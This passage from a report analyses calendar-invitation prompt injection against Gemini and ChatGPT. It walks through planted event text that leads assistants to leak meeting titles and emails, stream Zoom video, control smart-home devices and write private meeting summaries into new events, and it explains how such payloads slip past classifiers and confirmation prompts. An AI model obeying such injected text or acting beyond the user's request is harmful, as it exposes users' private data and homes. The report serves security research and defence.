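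| Leaking emails | Demonstrated with an email | Critical |
| Worm | Projection from the email leak | Critical |

The claim that the attack could be used for phishing requires only a small inference from the evidence. Gemini showed users a link the attacker had chosen, and that link could have led to a fake login page. Nassi and colleagues add that people may trust a link from Gemini more than one in a text message, which is plausible, but they did not test it on anyone. The attack also fails if the user does not type in a password.

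The worm, malware that spreads from one victim to the next, is more speculative. In the researchers' outline, the payload would extract the victim's contacts from their email and send them to the attacker's server, which would then email the same payload to those people. The experiment covered only a leak through the browser, and it used an email, so it provides little evidence about whether a worm could spread by invitation.

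The email leak was small. The payload was in an email's subject line, and the request that reached the researchers' site contained the subject of one message the user had received. The researchers rate leaking emails as critical because emails can contain sensitive information. A subject line can be sensitive too, but they did not report extracting the body of a message.

On the study's website, Nassi and colleagues say they demonstrated all of the attacks with a simple calendar invitation, but the email case contradicts this. The paper is also inconsistent about abusive content and spam. Its text describes invitation titles, while its summary table lists a Google Doc as the carrier for both, and for phishing. The text is probably right, because the printed payloads imitate the end of a list of events, which would make little sense in a document's name.

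#### Videos without success rates

Nassi and colleagues published videos of the attacks but did not report how many times they tried each one or how often it worked. A language model can respond differently to the same text each time, so one recording proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how reliably it works.

Invitations cost nothing to send, so an attacker with a long list of addresses could profit from a payload that seldom works. An attacker trying to stream video of a particular person would need the payload to work on that person, perhaps on the first attempt, because a failure could leave a suspicious title on the screen.

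Google's statement on the research called the techniques "theoretical", which understates the work, since the researchers attacked a live product and got it to act. Google could fairly have said that the researchers had no victims other than themselves. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, called real cases of prompt injection "exceedingly rare", as Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reported. According to Daily Security Review, he also said that Google had fixed the reported problem before anyone could exploit it.

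The researchers also wanted to refute the belief that attacking an AI system requires inside knowledge of the model, clusters of expensive processors and specialist training. Earlier research on fooling image classifiers often did assume these things. The demonstrations are good evidence against the belief, because a single working attack written in plain English is enough to disprove it.

"Invitation Is All You Need", the paper that describes the demonstrations, states a belief that applications built on language models were, as of early 2025, more susceptible to promptware than to traditional memory-safety exploits such as buffer overflows. It offers no measurements of either. It also predicts attacks on assistants that process messages as they arrive, which would need no question from the user, and payloads in public places such as restaurant listings on Google Maps. The study tested neither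 of these.

### How the study scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk assessment from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They gave each scenario one score for likelihood and one for impact, then looked up the combination in a grid.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. A higher number means an easier attack. Nearly all the scenarios have the same scores:

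| Factor | The researchers' judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | 3 |
| Expertise | The skills of a computing graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | Something users do often | 2 |

The six scores add up to 15, for an average of 2.5, which falls in the scale's "very likely" range of 2.4 to 3.0. Phishing scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to supply their details, so its average is lower, at about 2.2, or "likely".

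The study's expertise score assumes an attacker with roughly a bachelor's degree in computing. Some of the coverage left this out, and The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt* reported that the attacks need no technical expertise.

The researchers assessed impact in terms of financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy, and the worst of the four was supposed to determine the score. Losing a calendar event is a minor disruption, so a very likely attack that causes it is a medium risk. Leaking meeting titles is a severe loss of privacy, which makes the risk very high. Streaming video of someone in their home is critical in both impact and risk.

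The word "likely" can mislead here because all six factors concern how easy the attack is to attempt, not how often Gemini obeys the payload. An attack that failed every time could still score 2.5. The researchers title this part of their method "Likelihood/Practicality", and "practicality" describes it better.

Estimating how often the attack would succeed requires multiplying the probabilities of four steps: the event must appear on the calendar, the user must ask about it before its date has passed, the user must reply with a suitable word, and the model must comply. For illustration, if each step had an 80 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the attack would succeed about 41 percent of the time. Nassi and colleagues did not measure any of these probabilities. The smart-home attacks would also depend on what the victim has installed.

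However, the ratings are fairly robust under the researchers' own grid. The average of 2.5 is close to the threshold, and scoring any one factor a point lower would have reduced it to 2.33 and made the attacks only "likely". But every scenario rated high or above would still have been high or above. The total would have to fall from 15 to 10 before any of them dropped below high, and even then six would remain high. The ratings depend mostly on the impact scores, which are judgements about how bad each outcome would be.

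#### Checking the 73 percent

The study's best-known number is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Both The Decoder and Information Security Buzz repeated it. The paper's own list gives a slightly different result:

- 4 critical: Zoom video, windows, emails and the worm
- 2 very high: meeting titles and phishing
- 4 high: abusive content, the boiler, the lights and location
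- 3 medium: spam, event deletion and the download
- 1 low: disinformation

Ten of the 14 are high or above, which is 71 percent.

The difference is too small to affect anyone's view of the danger, but the paper does not explain how the 73 percent was calculated. In the abstract of a talk for CODE BLUE, another security conference, Nassi and colleagues counted 15 exploits instead of 14, and 11 out of 15 is 73 percent. An earlier version of the list may have had one more entry. Counting only the 11 scenarios that the researchers demonstrated themselves also gives 73 percent, since 8 of those are high or above, but this may be a coincidence.

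Two ratings also depart from the study's rules. The text gives disinformation a minor impact, which should make it a medium risk, but the list rates it low. The summary table gives the download a moderate effect on safety but a minor overall impact, although the overall impact is supposed to match the worst effect. Correcting the disinformation rating would leave the total at 10, while correcting the download's impact would make its risk high and bring the total to 11 of 14, or 79 percent.

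The headline percentage also depends on how the researchers divided the scenarios. The boiler, the lights and the windows count as three threats, although they use one technique against three devices. Had the researchers treated the smart home as a single threat, the list would have had 12 entries, 8 of them high or above, or 67 percent. The percentage describes only this list, not how many attacks on Gemini users would cause serious harm.

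### How the kill-chain paper classifies the attack

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, which first appeared in January 2026, uses the study as one of its two worked examples. It compares the Zoom scenario with the seven stages introduced earlier.

| Stage | In the Zoom attack |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The invitation brings the payload into Gemini's context |
| Privilege escalation | The payload persuades Gemini that its job is to open links |
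| Reconnaissance | None |
| Persistence | The event stays on the calendar, and Gemini may read it again |
| Command and control | None |
| Lateral movement | Gemini opens Zoom on the same phone |
| Actions on the objective | Zoom streams video of the user |

The attack covers five stages, and the paper classifies it as spyware because it ends in secret filming. Of the 36 incidents and studies in the paper's survey, nine reached five stages and none reached more. The attack didn't need reconnaissance, because the researchers already knew which assistant they were attacking and what it could do. It also lacked command and control, because the payload's orders were fixed and there was no channel for sending Gemini new ones after the invitation arrived.

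The paper uses "privilege escalation" to mean making a model willing to do something that it is already able to do. In ordinary computing, the term means gaining rights that the attacker did not have, such as an administrator's. Gemini already had permission to open links, and the false role changed its willingness to open them. The paper is inconsistent about the cause, as its summary table attributes the change to the delayed tool call and its worked example attributes it to the role.

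The classification of persistence has more practical value. The paper distinguishes instructions that an assistant must retrieve again from those in its saved memory, which return in every conversation. A calendar payload is the weaker kind because it returns only when the user asks about a period that includes the event. Closing the conversation still doesn't remove it. If the user starts a new chat the next morning and asks about the week, the same event title enters Gemini's context again.

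The Zoom attack passes through five stages, but not every attack in the study does. The event deletion stayed within Calendar, so it involved no lateral movement and would reach only four. Nassi co-wrote both papers, so the classification is not an independent assessment. The number of stages also doesn't measure how bad an attack is for the victim. Reading meeting titles through the browser and streaming video through Zoom both involve the same five stages, but most people would mind the video streaming much more.

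## Google's defences in Gemini and the January 2026 calendar leak

Google learned of the Gemini attacks almost six months before the public did. On February 22, 2025, Nassi and colleagues sent a report and videos to Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. They also told a few Google employees directly and asked them to pass the findings on. The researchers and Google met online on March 6.

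The 90 days that Google had asked for ended on May 23. On June 13, Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which described five defences. It named calendar invitations as one possible carrier of malicious instructions and thanked the three researchers, but did not describe their attacks. On June 26, Google gave the researchers a statement for their paper, in which it said the defences had reached users before publication. The paper was public by August 8, when Constantinescu (2025) summarised it in *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn*.

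### Where each defence acts

The stages of a calendar attack are delivery, storage, the user's trigger query, the unwanted action and its result. The five defences begin to work only after the user has asked a question and Gemini has fetched the events. They do not affect delivery or storage, which depend on Calendar's own controls.

| Defence | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Filter out retrieved text that contains malicious instructions | After the trigger query, before Gemini answers |
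| Security thought reinforcement | Adds reminders to do the user's task and ignore other instructions | While Gemini processes the events |
| Link redaction and image blocking | Remove suspicious links and keep outside images from loading | When Gemini displays its answer |
| Confirmation prompts | Ask the user to approve certain actions | Between the tool call and the action |
| User notices | Inform the user that Gemini has blocked something | After a defence has worked |

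Google also trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks to make them more likely to ignore injected instructions. The assistants in the 2025 demonstrations ran on earlier models.

#### Content classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case malicious or harmless. Google trained its classifiers on a catalogue of attacks that it compiled with help from outside researchers. If every item that Gemini retrieves contains malicious instructions, the user gets no answer. If only some do, Gemini leaves those out and answers from the rest. In Maya's case, it would list her three real meetings without mentioning the ferns.

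If a classifier wrongly flagged a genuine meeting as an attack, Gemini might leave it out of the day's list, and the user might miss it, having no reason to look for it. Google did not publish what share of attacks the classifiers miss or what share of harmless text they remove.

According to the post, Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. That figure describes Gmail's filters, not the new classifiers. An invitation that reaches the calendar without an email never passes through those filters.

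#### Reminders about the user's task

Google adds security instructions around the content of a prompt to remind the model to do what the user asked and ignore any hostile instructions in the material. It calls this technique security thought reinforcement. A diagram in the post also shows an extra reasoning step, which can block an answer even after the classifiers have found nothing wrong.

This defence suits the 2025 payloads, which faked the end of the event list, because a reminder placed after the real end would restate the user's question. But the reminder is also only text in the model's context, so the model may still follow the payload.

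#### Links and images

To display an image from the web, an application requests it from an address, and an attacker can arrange for that address to contain private data. The request then sends the data without the user clicking anything. Gemini does not load outside images, so EchoLeak, an attack that used this method, does not work against it, according to Google.

Gemini checks links using a system based on Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites. If the system flags a link as suspicious, the answer shows "suspicious link removed" instead. In the 2025 leak of six meeting titles, this could have removed the link that carried them before Gemini opened it.

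The check can miss a harmful link if the site has no bad reputation. An attacker can register a new address or use a legitimate service, as in the attack that opened a Zoom link to stream video of the user. Google told the researchers that it had "significantly improved" its detection of suspicious links, but did not explain how.

#### Confirmation prompts

In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete everything on Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events it found and asks whether to go ahead. According to the June 13 post, deleting an event "may" lead to a request for approval, so Gemini might not ask every time.

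The June 26 statement is broader. According to the full version that Nassi and colleagues printed, users must approve potentially risky operations that involve data in Workspace (Google's office applications), interactions between applications, or control of devices. These categories cover deleting a meeting, opening a window and starting a Zoom call.

Confirmation can help even when a payload has completely misled the model, because the action still needs the user's approval. It works best when the request is unexpected. Someone who has just thanked Gemini for a list of meetings will probably reject a request to open a window, but someone who has approved ten calendar changes that morning may approve an eleventh without reading it.

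The attacks that made Gemini read out abuse or promote a Kickstarter project would not trigger a confirmation prompt, because Gemini only had to write or speak. Google depends on the classifiers, the reminders and the model's training to stop them.

#### Notices to the user

After blocking an attack, Gemini can display a banner with a link to a help page. Google wants users to learn what attacks look like so that they can watch for similar ones. A notice could also help users remove the payload from their calendar. The malicious event stays there after the attack is blocked, and users can delete it only if they can work out which event caused the warning.

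Google reran the researchers' prompts and scenarios, along with many variations, and concluded that its defences were robust against the reported attacks. It did not publish the number of attempts or failures, and Nassi and colleagues did not report a retest of their own.

### What the researchers proposed

Nassi and colleagues proposed their own defences. Two of them, a separate context for each agent and a ban on agents starting other agents, resemble rules that the researchers had already bypassed in Gemini. The others are more interesting because they try to detect an attack from the assistant's behaviour rather than the payload's wording.

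When an agent uses more than one of its tools in a single inference (one run of the model, normally in response to one message), the user has to approve every tool after the first. An assistant could then list events without approval but would have to ask before deleting one in the same run.

The delayed payloads of 2025 expose a gap in this rule. Gemini listed the events after the user asked a question and deleted one only after the user thanked it, so each message may have involved just one tool. A count that restarts with every message would show nothing unusual. The researchers also suggest limiting each inference to one agent. The window attack could evade that limit in the same way, because the Calendar agent ran after one message and the Home agent after the next.

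Once the assistant has read outside data, it must ask for confirmation before it acts, and it may not start other agents or save anything to its long-term memory. The researchers call this control flow integrity, a term from conventional software security for making sure that a program runs only along the paths its developers intended. It closes the gap left by the previous rule, provided the restrictions still apply when the user sends the next message. It also gets in the way of normal use, since a user who asked about the day's meetings and then wanted the heating on would have to confirm an ordinary request.

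The assistant handles the request twice, once with the retrieved events and once in a simulated session without them. If the outcomes differ, the user has to confirm. In the window attack, the user says "thanks" and the assistant starts to open a window, but in the simulated session it only says "you're welcome". The difference shows that the instruction came from the calendar, not the user.

Many legitimate requests also depend on the calendar. If Maya asked her assistant to email everyone in her three o'clock meeting, the simulated session would have no addresses, so the two outcomes would differ even though nothing was wrong. Running each request twice also takes more computing, and a language model can respond differently to the same text, which would cause some false alarms. Nassi and colleagues propose the method but do not report testing it.

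**Simple checks on inputs and outputs** would look for offensive words and for the "@" sign that calls one of Gemini's agents by name. These checks take few resources to run and are harder to manipulate through wording than a language model. However, the payload for the Zoom attack contained no "@" sign, while ordinary event data contains many because it includes guests' email addresses.

The paper also recommends a countdown with a cancel button before an action, a notice after it, and a way to reverse it. A user can close a window again or restore a deleted meeting, but cannot take back meeting titles that have already been sent to somebody else's website. The researchers treat the countdown as a last resort because it relies on the user to stop the attack. They advise users to switch off every agent they do not need.

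### How the researchers scored the remaining risk

Nassi and colleagues then estimated how much a combination of their proposed defences would lower the risk. They scored the same six factors as before, with a higher score meaning an easier attack.

| Factor | Without the defences | With them | What the attacker would now need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | A cluster of the processors used for AI |
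| Expertise | 2 | 1 | Advanced knowledge of AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | No particular time |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | Details of how the defences work |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | Several months |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | Something users do often |

The total falls from 15 to 7. Dividing 7 by 6 gives about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" range, which runs from 0.6 up to 1.2. Combined with the unchanged impact scores, this makes six of the 14 scenarios medium risk, four low and four very low, so none remains high or critical.

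Raising any one factor by a single point would change the result. The total would be 8 and the average 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely". On the researchers' grid, the six medium risks, which include the leaks of emails and meeting titles and the video stream, would then be high again, and the four low risks would become medium. Of the four very low risks, spam, event deletion and the download would become low, while disinformation would stay very low because the paper's summary table lists its impact as negligible.

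Several of the points are questionable. The researchers give every class of attack the same six scores, although the classes do not get the same protection. They list all five defences against attacks that start another agent or application, but only the limit on chained actions against tool misuse, such as deleting an event. It is hard to see why getting round one defence should take the same equipment and months of work as getting round five.

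The scores also apply only to the first attacker to get past the defences. Once somebody has published or sold a working payload, the next person can copy it in a minute on a laptop. The scores for equipment, expertise and preparation time would then return to roughly their old values until the company fixed the problem.

All of these numbers are the researchers' judgements. They did not build the combination of defences and test it against attacks, and their calculation does not measure the defences Google deployed. The abstract's phrase "deployed mitigations" makes it easy to mistake the lower ratings for an assessment of Gemini after the fixes. Google's confirmation prompts overlap with the researchers' proposals, but Google has not announced anything like the proposed comparison with and without outside data.

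### The January 2026 leak

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on January 19 that researchers had again used a calendar invitation to take private data from Gemini. Miggo, the application security company behind the finding, describes in *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* a dormant payload in a standard invitation that made it possible to bypass Google Calendar's privacy controls.

The payload was in the event's description instead of its title. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) and CyberInsider give matching accounts of what happened:

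1. The researchers sent the target an invitation. Its description asked for a summary of all the target's meetings on a particular day, including private ones.
2. The target asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday.
3. Gemini fetched the events for that day to check, and the description entered its context with the rest.
4. Gemini created a new event titled "free" and wrote the summary into that event's description.
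5. Gemini told the target "it's a free time slot", as the payload had instructed.

A question about availability is a particularly good trigger query for an attacker because the assistant has to read every event on that date to answer it. The user expects only a yes or a no, rather than a list in which an unfamiliar event might stand out. The false reply also fitted the question, so the target had no sign that Gemini had done anything else.

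SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as working "without user interaction". That is true in that the target did not open the invitation or click a link, but they did have to ask Gemini a question. The attack still required less from the victim than most of the 2025 demonstrations, in which Gemini acted only after a second message such as "thanks".

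#### Who could read the new event

Gemini wrote the summary into a new event in the target's own calendar, so the attacker could read it only if they had access to that calendar. Miggo's researchers wrote that the event was visible to the attacker in "many enterprise calendar configurations", as The Hacker News reported. CyberInsider also reported that the result depended on the organisation's sharing settings.

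In many companies, employees can open each other's calendars to find a time for a meeting. Colleagues who can see event details could read the summary in the new event's description, but those who can see only whether someone is free or busy would see just a block of time. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) adds that anyone with a link to the event might also be able to read it, but does not explain how an attacker would get the link.

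The most plausible attacker is therefore a colleague, or an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account. They may already see most of the target's calendar, but the attack also gives them the content of meetings marked as private, because Gemini can read those on the target's behalf and the new event did not inherit their protection. A colleague's invitation also gets through the known-sender option, so someone who can read the new event can usually deliver the payload too.

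A stranger with only an email address might still get the event onto the calendar and make Gemini write the summary, but could not read it if the company does not share calendars with outsiders. None of the accounts mentions Gemini adding the attacker as a guest to the new event, which would have let the attacker read the summary anyway.

#### An exfiltration route inside the calendar

The 2025 leak of meeting titles needed a browser to send the data out. The January attack used only the calendar, which contained both the stranger's text and the private meetings, and where Gemini could write text that other people could read. Link redaction did not help because the attack involved no link, and a rule against starting other agents would not have applied because Gemini needed only its calendar tools.

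The Hacker News also reported a similar leak that did not involve calendars. Praetorian, another security company, got assistants to encode their developers' hidden instructions and write them into the fields of a form. Praetorian argued more generally that data may leak through any field, log or file that a model can write to, however well the developers protect the chat window.

### Why ordinary wording got past the safeguards

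The January payload looked like something the calendar's owner might have typed, since people do ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings, create an event and put notes in its description. SecurityWeek reports that Miggo's researchers called the text "syntactically innocuous", meaning that its form was not suspicious. It did harm only because Gemini carried it out with permission to read and change the target's calendar.

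Conventional security tools often search for suspicious strings, such as fragments of database commands in a web form. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, argued that this approach fails when the attack is written in normal language. The 2025 payloads had many more features that a filter could detect, including fake markers, invented roles and trigger words. A classifier trained on those payloads can learn their common features, but a polite request for a summary has few of them.

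Google's classifiers are machine learning models and can do more than match strings, so Eliyahu's criticism only partly applies to them. CyberInsider reports that Gemini already had a separate model for checking prompts when the attack succeeded. A classifier that sees only the text may be unable to tell whether an instruction is hostile, because the same sentence is legitimate if the user writes it and hostile if a stranger does. A stricter classifier would also reject a colleague's harmless note asking people to schedule a follow-up meeting.

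Telling the two apart requires information about where the text came from and what the model is about to do with it. Eliyahu recommended tracking the origin of data and controlling the model's privileges while it runs, as a company would for any other application. Miggo sells application security, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Nassi and colleagues reached a similar one with their check on what the model does after reading outside data.

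That check would probably have caught the January attack, since Gemini created an event straight after reading a stranger's description. The limit on chained actions might also have caught it, because Gemini apparently listed events and created one in response to a single message. The comparison between two runs might have worked too, since an assistant that hasn't seen the calendar's contents has no reason to create an event when asked about Saturday. Searching for offensive words would not have caught it. These are inferences from how the proposals work, as nobody has published a test of them against this payload.

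The attack also bears on the low scores for equipment and preparation time. The researchers had assumed that an attacker facing good defences would need a cluster of processors and several months. According to CyberInsider, the January attack used only natural language. It does not directly refute the estimate, because it got past Google's defences rather than the combination in the paper, but it suggests that plainer wording may help an attacker more than extra computing power.

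### Whether Gemini asked before creating the event

A confirmation prompt could have stopped the leak. If Gemini had shown the new event and its description before saving it, the target, who had only asked whether they were free, would have seen that the description contained a summary of their private meetings.

Google had confirmation prompts in Gemini by June 2025, but the example it published was for deleting an event. In its statement to Nassi and colleagues, Google referred to "potentially risky operations involving Workspace data", which may or may not include creating an event. Creating an event looks less dangerous than deleting one because it destroys nothing and the user can undo it. People also ask for it so often that a prompt each time would be annoying.

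According to CyberInsider, the target of the January attack did not have to approve any permissions, so Gemini seems to have created the event without asking. It is unclear from public accounts whether the confirmation requirement excluded new events at the time or covered them but failed to apply. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it, but neither SecurityWeek nor The Hacker News describes the fix, so it is also unclear whether Gemini now asks before it creates an event.

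A confirmation prompt that showed only the event's title would have been much less useful, because the new event was called "free" and a user who had just asked whether they were free might well have approved it.

After the disclosure, Malwarebytes recommended that users decline or ignore invitations from unknown senders, but an ignored invitation can remain on the calendar, where Gemini will read it. Malwarebytes also urged caution with requests such as "all my meetings", although a question about a single Saturday was enough to start this attack. Its suggestion that organisations restrict who can see event details is more useful, because this would have hidden the summary from most colleagues even after Gemini had written it.

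### Text that the user cannot see

An attacker can also write instructions that the model can read but the user cannot see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that most programs do not display. In a technique called ASCII smuggling, an attacker writes an instruction in these characters and adds it to visible text.

Cyber Security News describes a typed prompt that appeared on the screen as a request for five random words. Invisible characters after the request contained a different instruction, and Gemini printed only "FireTail", the name of a security company. Gemini's software had not removed the invisible characters before passing the prompt to the model.

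Google does not regard this as a true security bug and has no plans to fix it, according to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, which cites the technology site BleepingComputer. An organiser could try the same technique in an event's title or description, since these are also text. If Calendar kept the characters, even a recipient who read every line of the event would find nothing wrong with it.

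Invisible characters are unusually simple to deal with compared with other problems in this area, because software can delete them before the text reaches the model without having to understand the instruction. Developers would have to keep some that have proper uses, such as joining the parts of some emoji. Deleting the rest would not stop a payload like Miggo's, which was written in readable text in the event's description.

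### Google's update of April 2026

Less than three months after the calendar leak became public, Google explained how it keeps its defences up to date. Gavish (2026), who works on Google's security team for generative AI, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated systems that generate and refine payloads, its bug bounty programme and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know it, and record it in a central catalogue. A tool called Simula then produces variants, which Google uses to update four kinds of defence.

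| Kind of defence | Examples | How Google updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Confirmation prompts, link cleaning, limits on chained tool calls | Changes a setting in a central policy engine |
| Machine learning models | Systems trained to recognise attacks | Retrains them on the new variants |
| Defences based on language models | Models that follow security instructions | Rewrites the instructions and tests them again |
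| Gemini itself | Training to ignore instructions within data | Trains it on synthetic data and recent attacks |

The fixed rules are the quickest to change, so Google can respond to an urgent attack by blocking a particular pattern of text while it retrains the defences that take longer to update. An attacker can often get round such a block by rewording the payload.

The limits on chained tool calls are the defence most relevant to the January leak, and Google had not listed them among its five defences in June 2025. Such a limit could prevent Gemini from creating an event with private details immediately after reading a stranger's invitation. Gavish does not specify which sequences the limits restrict or when Google introduced them, so it is unclear whether they are part of the fix for Miggo's attack.

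Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on Workspace applications with the defence on and with it off. This is a sound way to find out what each layer contributes, and the 2025 study lacked this kind of evidence. Google also keeps some of the synthetic attacks out of the training data so that it can test its models on examples they were not trained on.

Those test examples are still variants of attacks in Google's catalogue. A good result shows that a defence can handle rewordings of a known method, which would have been very useful against the payloads of 2025. It is weaker evidence that the defence would stop a method nobody has reported yet. Gavish says the tests cover Gmail and Docs but does not mention Calendar. He reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but doesn't give the rate before or after.

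## The 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's calendar connector

On September 12, 2025, Eito Miyamura posted a video on X in which a calendar invitation led ChatGPT to send private email data to an attacker. Miyamura founded EdisonWatch, a company that monitors how AI tools use a business's software and enforces company rules on them. OpenAI controls ChatGPT but not the calendars and mailboxes that people connect to it, whereas Google runs both Gemini and Google Calendar and can respond to an attack like Miggo's in either product.

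The fullest account of the attack is in SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT's Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*:

1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation that contains a jailbreak prompt.
2. The victim, who does not have to accept the invitation, asks ChatGPT to check their calendar and help them prepare for the day.
3. ChatGPT reads the event, follows the payload and searches the victim's inbox for sensitive information.
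4. ChatGPT sends what it finds to an email address that the attacker has chosen.

This attack is better suited to a request for help with the day than to a question about whether Saturday is free. Preparing for a meeting often involves reading related emails, so an inbox search would not seem out of place.

Miyamura published a thread and a video, not a paper. The press reports from that month do not give the number of attempts or the success rate, and none mentions an independent replication. Like the Gemini videos, his video shows only that the attack can work.

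EdisonWatch did not report the finding to OpenAI, on the grounds that the weakness was of a known type and not specific to ChatGPT.

### What each step needed

The attacker needed only the victim's email address. Everything else came from permissions that the victim had already given.

| Step | What it needed | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| The event appears on the calendar | An auto-add setting that lets the sender's events through | The victim, in Google Calendar |
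| ChatGPT reads the event | Read access to the calendar | The victim, when connecting the account |
| ChatGPT searches the inbox | Read access to email | The victim, when connecting the account |
| ChatGPT sends the message | A tool that can send email, and approval to use it | The victim, when adding the tool and again when ChatGPT asks |

People who want an assistant to help with their day are likely to let it read their calendar and email. In September 2025, far fewer people had given ChatGPT a way to send email. The reports disagree about which kind of connection Miyamura used.

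### Built-in connectors or developer mode

Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT's Gmail connector and leak emails* attributes the leak to the Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts connectors that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT the month before. OpenAI released them to Pro subscribers on August 12 and to Plus subscribers a day later, according to a copy of the release notes on Devicebase.

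SecurityWeek attributes the attack to developer mode, a separate feature. In developer mode, a user connects ChatGPT to a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and ChatGPT can then use the server's tools. MCP is a connection standard that Google's Calendar server also uses.

Miyamura's own statements support SecurityWeek's account. In a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces in part, he wrote that OpenAI had added full MCP support "on Wednesday", which was September 10, four weeks after the built-in connectors came out. *Google Calendar Invites Can Trigger ChatGPT Data Leaks* (Miliani, 2025) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made MCP available only in developer mode.

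The built-in Gmail connector apparently could not send email at the time. InfoQ (2025) reported that, before developer mode, ChatGPT's own tools were mostly limited to reading or fetching data. Carnegie Mellon University says the connectors can't compose an email in Google Mail, and BYU's *How to Enable ChatGPT Connectors* says ChatGPT could draft an Outlook message but not send it. The universities' guides may describe a different month or version of ChatGPT, but they are consistent with InfoQ's report. The built-in connectors could have read the invitation and searched the inbox, but sending the message to the attacker required a tool from developer mode.

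The reports do not identify the server that provided this tool. The weakness was in the model, which treated a stranger's text as an instruction. Awogbemila's *Warning* misleadingly describes the attack as exploiting a vulnerability in MCP. The published accounts show no fault in the protocol, which carried the event to the model and the model's tool calls back, as it should.

#### Who was exposed

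At launch, OpenAI offered developer mode to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT*. They had to turn it on in the advanced settings and add a server. According to OpenAI's current guide, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, users also need to select developer mode and the apps they want in each conversation.

The built-in connectors took less effort to use because ChatGPT consulted them automatically. As Tom's Hardware noted, a casual question about the day could then bring in a stranger's event. But these users' email could not have been stolen by the method shown in the video, because ChatGPT had no way to send it. Injected instructions could still have made ChatGPT give them a false answer about their meetings.

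The full attack therefore threatened a fairly small group of users, and OpenAI had warned them that developer mode was "powerful but dangerous". Simon Willison doubted the warnings would help much. In *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, a Hacker News discussion started by meetpateltech, he wondered how many people would turn the feature on without understanding the risks.

### Whether people read what they approve

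ChatGPT also had to ask for approval before it sent the message. Miyamura acknowledged this but argued that "decision fatigue is a real thing" and that ordinary people would trust the AI and "click approve, approve, approve".

The number of requests a user would have to approve depends on how the server's tools are labelled. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT by default asks for confirmation before write actions, which change or send something, but not before read actions. It treats a tool as a write action unless the server's developer has labelled it as read-only. If the tools are labelled correctly, Maya would see a single request, to send an email she had not asked for. If they are unlabelled, ChatGPT might first ask to list her events and then to search her inbox, so she would have approved two sensible requests before the harmful one appeared.

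She can catch the attack by expanding the request to see everything ChatGPT is about to pass to the tool, including the recipient's address. However, these details are in JSON, a format programmers use to exchange data. A developer would find the address quickly, but someone who had followed a tutorial to connect their mailbox might not know where to look.

ChatGPT may not request approval before sending the email, because a user can have it remember an earlier approval for the rest of a conversation. That approval applies to the tool, regardless of the recipient. If Maya had ChatGPT email a colleague, let it remember her approval, and then asked about her day, the payload's message could go out without another prompt. OpenAI advises users to do this only if they trust the application behind the tool. This advice protects them from a malicious server, but in Miyamura's scenario the server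 can be trustworthy because the hostile text comes from the calendar.

#### The evidence for approval fatigue

Miyamura did not measure how people respond to these prompts. His company sells a different kind of control, so it benefits if customers believe that approvals fail.

A request on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, shows how the habit can form. The user has ChatGPT update project pages in Notion, a note-taking application, and approves each change. The user asks for an option to always allow such changes because the repeated prompts slow the work down. This is only one person's experience, and the user was right to approve the changes.

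Research on tiredness among people who supervise AI agents offers some indirect support for Miyamura's point. Elezea's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) quotes a study that defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Participants described mental fog, difficulty focusing and slower decisions. People in this state would plausibly check approval requests less carefully, but the quoted findings are about supervision in general and don't measure how often people approve harmful actions.

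As with the attacks on Gemini, even a low approval rate could be enough for an attacker with a long list of addresses. If one person in 50 approved the prompt, a thousand attacks that reached it would expose 20 mailboxes.

OpenAI labels developer mode "Elevated Risk" and does not claim that approvals solve the problem. The label marks features whose dangers, especially prompt injection, "aren't yet fully addressed" by the industry's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers these features outside its standard warranties, and users should turn them on only if they understand the risks. Miyamura objects that many users will not understand those risks.

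### What ChatGPT can do with a calendar in late 2026

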